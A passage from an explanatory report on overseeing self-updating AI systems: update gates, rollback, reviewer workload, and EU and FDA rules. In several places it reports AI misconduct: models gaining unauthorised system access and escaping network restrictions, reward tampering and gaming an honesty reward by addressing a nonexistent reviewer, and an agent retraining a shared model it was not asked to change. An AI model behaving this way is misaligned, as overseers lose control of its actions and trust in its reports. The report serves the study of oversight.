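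The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect. In the experiments with lists of numbers, penalising large weight changes made some hidden preferences spread more strongly. A cap on changes in behaviour is more useful. For example, the retailer could run the current and updated versions on 1,000 stored refund disputes and hold the update if more than 30 decisions changed.

### What an update gate can catch

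The retailer's current gate lets a new version through if its test score has not fallen. Suppose 40 of the 500 answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the new version is exactly as good as the old one, it has about a 44% chance of scoring lower, so the gate would reject many harmless updates.

A version that is really two points worse has about a 7% chance of passing. If the system can submit ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. The company should limit the number of attempts and record the rejected versions as well as the accepted ones.

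In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) built and tested software that surrounds a chat model with safety instructions and rules. Another model proposes changes to these instructions and rules, one small update at a time. New text can't exceed 500 characters or contain phrases such as "always comply". The software then tests the update on separate questions and keeps it only if harmful replies don't increase, needless refusals don't rise beyond a small margin, and at least one of the two falls. It stores every version, logs every decision in a ledger that nobody can rewrite, and restores the previous files exactly after a rejection.

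In the first experiment, these limits and tests stopped nine of eleven distinct proposals, including two that would have increased harmful replies. People also changed the gate. One update failed at first because a single test result was missing, so the team corrected the comparison and tested the update again. An auditor can see both decisions in the ledger.

The two accepted updates brought no statistically significant improvement in the final test. The gate had tested them on only one model. On a second model, harmful requests succeeded 10.7% of the time with the updated software and 1.3% without any. This difference wasn't significant either, but Khan and colleagues required later updates to pass on both models. They tested the whole mechanism only on text files, not on model weights.

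A system's own forecasts are a poor substitute for an outside test. Lin and colleagues had their agent predict which tasks each edit would fix and which it might break. The agent predicted the fixes reliably but failed to predict which tasks the edits would break.

Tests run by people can also miss damage. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty security exercise with no permitted solution.

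### Promotion by people, demotion by software

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, June 2026) proposes a framework with different rules for giving an AI agent more freedom and taking it away. The agent starts by watching a professional at work. It then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, later writes drafts that a person must approve before they take effect, and finally works alone under monitoring. The agent moves through these levels separately for each skill.

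The main measure is the correction rate in a window W of consecutive outputs:

ρ(W) = outputs that a person corrected / all outputs in W

After the watching stage, an agent can be promoted only if its correction rate is below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier. If a validated quality scorer exists, enough of the agent's outputs must also score above a set level. A person must then record an authorisation, because the agent can't promote itself. The agent is demoted automatically if its correction rate passes another threshold or its inputs differ too much from familiar ones, and it needs a new authorisation to move up again. Making promotion harder than demotion is reasonable because a mistaken promotion can harm customers, while a needless demotion only adds some review.

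The framework initially stores corrections as notes and changes the model's weights only once enough have accumulated, though the threshold remains undecided. Weber and Taneja state that every update is traceable to a human correction or decision, but their design also turns an automatic scorer's rankings into training pairs. Their pilot gave each of these pairs a weight of 0.35, compared with 1 for a human correction. If the system wrote four candidate replies, the top-ranked reply would produce three pairs with a combined weight of 1.05, so the scorer would influence training about as much as the person.

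The pilot didn't test promotion, demotion or weight updates. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another model judged quality. Average quality fell to 0.930 when the topic changed and returned to 0.957 when the software switched to a different way of answering. Weber and Taneja work at Pheo, the company behind the framework, and present the pilot as an illustration.

### Staged release and rollback

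A staged release limits how many people encounter a fault that the gate missed. The retailer could give the new version 5% of its messages for a day, or about 357 conversations. A fault that affects 1% of conversations would have a 97% chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects one in 1,000 would have only a 30% chance. Someone would still have to recognise the fault, and a wrongly refused refund might not produce a complaint until the following week.

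OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Releasing a model in stages can reveal faults that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited use by OpenAI staff exposed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

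For rollback to be automatic, the retailer must set a trigger in advance. Suppose 2% of conversations normally lead to a complaint, which is about seven a day in the trial group. If 15 complaints in a day trigger a rollback, a healthy version would be rolled back on fewer than 1% of days. A version that doubled the complaint rate would reach 15 on slightly under half of days, so it might run for two or three days before being rolled back. A lower trigger would catch a bad version sooner but cause more false alarms. Other sensible triggers are failing a repeat of the fixed test and finding a bad source in the data manifest.

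The company also has to decide what to do when nobody is sure whether an alert is real. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for alerts of the highest priority. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds.

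Keeping old versions of a model takes little storage. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a year of weekly copies would fit on a one-terabyte drive.

### What a rollback leaves behind

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a version from before this behaviour and changed the training tasks, since the old ones could have taught the model the same habits again.

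The retailer would have this problem if it restored only the weights. Suppose a faulty version goes live on Monday and the retailer replaces it on Friday morning. The faulty version wrote the replies on four of the week's seven days, so its replies make up about 57% of the pool from which the restored model selects training data on Sunday. The restored model could then learn the fault from those replies.

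The fault can also reach other models, for instance if another team trained a search tool on those replies or the faulty version scored someone else's data. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model's output, including data generation and scoring, so they can remove its effects.

With a good manifest, an engineer can list everything the faulty version wrote, selected or scored, take it out of the pool, and find the later models that trained on it. Those models may need a rollback too.

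### Safety cases and checks on training tasks

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends it to training, and proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

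Under OpenAI's proposal, AI agents would clean up the training sets and people would review them manually, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Developers should adjust the scoring to penalise models that exploit a task, and store records of agents' actions so that nobody can edit them. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and IT之家 reports that any one of them could veto the training run.

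These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining data or models in use, so they wouldn't cover a system like the retailer's, which fine-tunes itself on customers' conversations. The Indian Express also gives no figure for how much of the data people should read. If people see only what the cleaning agents pass on, the agents still decide most cases.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, which combine tasks with a way to score them, faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to its environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process, and required every repaired environment to pass a new check before being used in another training run. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

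Anthropic also ran an experiment that suggests why such checks matter. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that flawed environments can cause serious harm when concentrated, but an ordinary training run would mix them with many sound ones.

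After the incidents in the summer, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. At the end of August, some were still waiting for manual review. The company doesn't disclose how many environments it has, how many were written by models, or how many faulty ones its checks miss.

### When updates outpace reviewers

An obvious objection to human approval is that it becomes a formality when updates are frequent. Whether it does depends partly on simple arithmetic. Suppose the retailer's engineer reads 200 of the 2,000 selected conversations at 30 seconds each, then spends 50 minutes on the test results and her decision. The weekly review takes

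T = U(c + ns)

where U is the number of updates, c is the fixed time for each one, n is the number of examples she reads per update, and s is the time per example.

| Schedule | Reading per week | Tests and decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update a week | 1.7 hours | 0.8 hours | 2.5 hours |
| One an hour, each with 2,000 new examples | 280 hours | 140 hours | 420 hours |
| One an hour, with 2,000 examples divided among the week's updates | 1.7 hours | 140 hours | 142 hours |

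Reviewing hourly updates would take between four and eleven people working 40 hours a week. Cursor's five-hour training cycle would allow about 34 updates a week, which would take 84 hours to review at about 2.5 hours each.

If the retailer had only one engineer to review the 168 hourly updates, she would have 14 minutes for each, even if every update waited until she was at work. In that time, she could read 28 conversations if she skipped the test results. If 20 of the 2,000 examples were bad, she would have a 25% chance of seeing at least one, compared with 88% if she read 200.

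A reviewer with enough time can still stop checking carefully, and the correction rate then falls just as it would if the system had improved. Weber and Taneja recommend planting known errors from time to time. Suppose the engineer corrects 2% of replies but catches only 4 of 20 planted errors, or 20%. The true error rate is probably nearer 2% ÷ 0.2 = 10%, and the system should not get more freedom. People can also fail at the decision itself. At Anthropic, some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in training.

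Manheim and Homewood point out that control requires either limits defined in advance or human judgement at the time. Engineers set limits in advance for fuel-injection pumps, which work too fast for anyone to supervise. The retailer could do the same with hourly updates by having software test them away from customers and the engineer approve one release a week. If it needed hourly releases, she could approve the caps and triggers instead of each version. People would then control the range of permitted changes, but describing each update as human-approved would be misleading. This approach works only for problems the limits anticipate.

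### The price of waiting

Another objection is that a company that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't, but the retailer loses little from a short wait. If a typical update raises the share of correct replies by 0.5 percentage points, a one-day delay means about 36 fewer good replies. A faulty update that spoils 5% of replies for a week ruins about 2,500. Leaving aside the engineer's time, the delay is worthwhile if it prevents such a fault in more than one update in 70.

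The burden is much greater for a leading laboratory. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it says its stronger security caused "great cost and delays" to research. It estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In November, OpenAI said its new requirements were slowing releases.

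But weak controls cause delays too. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one got past its network restrictions in September. Anthropic's month-long freeze also came after new environments had been added faster than they could be checked. Earlier limits might have prevented some of this lost time, although nobody has measured how much.

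Competition is more concerning when rivals don't accept the same limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI argues that a laboratory can fall behind if it alone holds back. It proposes common thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. It has not yet decided where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

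## What does the law require of a system that keeps learning?

The European Union's AI Act and US rules on medical devices both allow a system to keep learning after sale if its maker describes the expected changes in advance. They differ in who checks that description. Neither requires a person to choose the training data.

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, education and law enforcement (Annex III) and AI in products such as medical devices (Annex I). The retailer's customer-service model would normally fall outside both groups, so these duties would not apply to it, however often it retrained itself. They would apply if the retailer used AI to screen job applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, works through that case. It is part of a series that had support or input from Apple,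 Booking.com and Microsoft.

### Feedback loops and data governance

Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Their providers (roughly, the companies that develop them and sell them under their own name) must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

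Suppose the hiring system retrains each year on how well new employees performed. The retailer hires only people the system shortlisted, so the system gets no data on whether it was wrong about the others. If it wrongly marks down applicants with a career break, hardly any of them will appear in next year's data to correct the error. One remedy is to interview a random 5% of those it rejects, or 45 people out of 900. The extra interviews cost money but provide evidence about applicants the system would otherwise exclude.

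The feedback-loop duty concerns biased outputs, so a model that gradually stopped refusing dangerous requests might not breach it. But the same article also requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, including measures against data poisoning.

Article 10 governs the training data. Providers must have suitable practices covering the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, the assumptions behind it, and any gaps. They must look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. *CHAPTER III*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives the wording of both articles before this year's amendments.

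The law covers how training data is selected, so a list of approved sources is not enough. If a model selected 2,000 job applications from a retailer's own files and left out nearly everyone over 50, every application would be genuine, but the training set would probably not be representative. A provider could still let a model select the data, as long as the provider could describe how the selection works and check the result.

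The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer can therefore run a self-training loop in the laboratory without triggering the rule on feedback loops. If the developer then sells the result as a high-risk system, Article 10 still applies to the data used to develop it.

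### Changes set out in advance

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification." For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes.

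Suppose the hiring system's documentation allows monthly retraining on the latest 12 months of applications, provided that the shortlisting rate for women stays between 80% and 125% of the rate for men. At the first assessment, the system shortlists 20% of men and 18% of women, a ratio of 90%. If a later version shortlists 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio falls to 75%, which is outside the limits, and releasing that version would probably require a new assessment. If it shortlisted 17% of women instead, the ratio would be 85%, which is within the limits.

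The provider decides how widely to set the limits. CERRE calls this a strategic choice because a broad first assessment leaves fewer later changes to reassess. For most systems in Annex III, including those for hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. A provider could therefore set generous limits and approve them, although a regulator could challenge them later.

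It is often unclear which changes are substantial. CERRE gives the example of an employer that adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page, which might change the risks without changing any code or training data. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This could happen to an employer that retrains a tool it bought.

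Another of CERRE's cases shows a limit of judging each system separately. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' surgical risk, and its scores feed two others, which recommend anaesthetic doses and monitor patients for deterioration after surgery. The vendor of the risk system retrains its model within its declared limits, and accuracy improves for elderly patients. But retraining also changes the distribution of the scores, so the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range their makers tested. Care could get worse even though no single system underwent a substantial modification.

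### When the EU rules apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Articles 10 and 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I. Until then, Article 43 does not apply to any high-risk systems.

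A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 and retrains every week may soon have weights that share little with the originals, but it is debatable whether new weights alone count as a change of "design".

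The European Union also widened the legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. It used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, but now also covers the companies that use those systems, as well as other AI systems and models, under the same strict safeguards.

### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A significant change requires a new submission. In 2019 the agency proposed an alternative for AI, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress authorized it by law in December 2022.

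The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often updates will happen, and whether software or people will make them.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
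- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the maker's plan for future changes together with the device. The maker can then make the changes listed in the plan without asking again, if it follows the plan's protocol. The agency recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Test data must never have been used in training, and should generally come from different sites than the training data.

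For example, the plan for a program that flags signs of a collapsed lung in adults' chest X-rays might allow retraining every six months on new X-rays from the same kinds of machine. Each new version would then have to be tested on 400 X-rays that show the condition, from hospitals that supplied no training data. It would pass only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share it detects was at least 90%.

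If a new version detects 376 of the 400 (94%), the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06/400), or about 1.2 percentage points. The lower end is 94 − 1.96 × 1.2, or about 91.7%, so the version passes. A version that detects 368 (92%) has a lower end of 89.3% and fails, even though it detects more than 90%. A real plan would also need tests for false alarms and for different groups of patients.

| Change to the X-ray program | New submission? |
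|---|---|
| Retraining as planned, with a passing result | No |
| Using images from another make of machine | No, if the plan lists this change and the tests succeed |
| Releasing the version that failed | Very likely |
| Lowering the pass mark from 90% to 88% | Generally yes, because this changes the plan |
| Offering the program for children | Very likely, because the FDA authorised it for adults |

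If the maker wanted a model to select the training X-rays, the protocol would presumably have to describe that under data collection. If the maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell and the FDA can have it seized.

One provision also limits slow drift. Many makers get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already authorised. If the older device has changed under a plan, the FDA requires makers to compare the new device with the version from before those changes. They can use the changed version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

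### How widely makers use the plans

An FDA presentation notes that the plans are optional, and most makers of AI devices don't use them. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports this finding from research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who studied 2023 to 2025 and called the low use a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. Low use doesn't show that the plans fail, since some makers may rarely retrain their models and others may find it easier to submit an occasional change than to predict every change in advance.

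Devices with an authorised plan can change without a new FDA review, but their makers still have to test every update. The FDA also "will consider" plans for automatic changes and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for them. There appears to be no well-documented case of an authorised device that retrains its own model and puts the result into use without anyone checking it.

### What training-data summaries reveal

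Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template, from July 2025, divides the data into public datasets, licensed data, web pages, user data and synthetic data. Providers must disclose whether they used AI-generated data and identify the models that produced it. If training continues after release, they should update the summary at least every six months. A system that retrains weekly would do so about 26 times in that period.

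California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, applies to generative AI that the public in California can use. Developers must publish a general description of their datasets, including the sources, the approximate number of examples, any cleaning or other processing, and whether they used synthetic data. They must do this again before releasing a substantially modified version. Retraining or fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification.

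Both laws therefore require developers to disclose something about data that a model wrote, but very little about data that a model selected. If the retailer had to publish such a summary, it could truthfully describe 2,000 real customer conversations a week, with personal details removed. A reader would not learn that the model had selected the conversations or that it had cut refund disputes from 20% to 2%. A developer that lists FineWeb-Edu reveals more, but only because that dataset's creators published their rubric and threshold.

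A broad summary can help an author find out whether a company used a particular website, but it can't replace a data manifest. Developers have reason to keep their manifests confidential, since a good selection method is valuable, but they could show the manifests to a regulator without publishing them.

### The objection to one-time testing

A partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal argues in Mint that continual learning will undermine current regulation. A test before release shows only what a model could do on the day of the test. A small model could also become much more capable through later training while staying below any threshold based on size or computing power. In one of the column's examples, a law firm's model learns from every opinion and correction until it is exceptionally good at finding loopholes, which criminals could exploit.

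The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 7 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²³ operations. If the model then learns from 2,000 conversations of 500 tokens every week, each weekly update adds about 4.2 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, the model would reach the threshold after around four million years, regardless of how much its behaviour had changed.

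Defenders of the current rules can reply that the threshold is meant to identify the models that deserve the closest attention, not to detect such changes. The Commission can also designate other models for different reasons. The high-risk duties depend on a system's use, not its size, so they cover even a tiny hiring model. Changes outside the declared limits need a new assessment, and providers must monitor their systems after sale. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn.

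These replies work well for the X-ray program and the hiring system, but less well for the law firm's model, which is probably too small for the systemic-risk rules and is not on the high-risk list. Even if a system is covered, monitoring could miss a hidden preference or a request the system no longer refuses.

The problem is more urgent if products that change their weights through use will arrive soon. Few products do this now. According to the Mint column, more will before long, but its main evidence is SEAL's success on a few hand-picked puzzles. That is weak support for the claim that small models will soon perform better than their size suggests.

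### Who pays for what a system learns

The column in Mint proposes making companies that use continually learning models strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they took. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive further training, but would not be liable for what users then teach the model. The column compares this to electricity, where the supplier's liability ends at the meter and the household is responsible for its own wiring.

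The comparison fits a law firm that trains a model on its own files, because the firm chooses the data and can stop the training. It fits Cursor's Composer less well, because its customers control neither the data nor the updates. Even the law firm may not be able to tell whether a fault came from its files or from the developer's learning procedure.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive puts more of the burden on makers. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective. A maker is normally not liable for a defect that arose after the product reached the market, unless it came from software or updates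 under the maker's control. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control can be liable as its manufacturer.

The directive covers losses such as injury and damage to private property, so a patient injured by the wrong dose could claim under it. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as a wrongly refused refund.

In the hospital example, strict liability for users would make the hospital pay for harm caused by the first vendor's update, even though the hospital had changed nothing. This would give the hospital a strong reason to test the three systems together. Under the directive, the patient would have to show that at least one of the products was defective, which could be difficult because the updated system had become more accurate and the other two had not changed. Liability based on control would depend on who chose the data, who released the update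 and who could have tested the combination. This seems fairer, but the patient would first have to find out who did each of these things.

The directive partly helps with this by letting a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A company that keeps its old weights, test results and data manifests is therefore better able to defend itself.

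Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI agent extends its own task. CERRE points out that a general-purpose agent could start doing high-risk work, such as screening applicants, without anyone having deployed it for that purpose. Under the Act, whoever changes a system's purpose becomes its provider, but in this case no person would have made the change. Responsibility is similarly hard to assign in the kelp experiment, in which an agent retrained a shared model that nobody had asked it to change.
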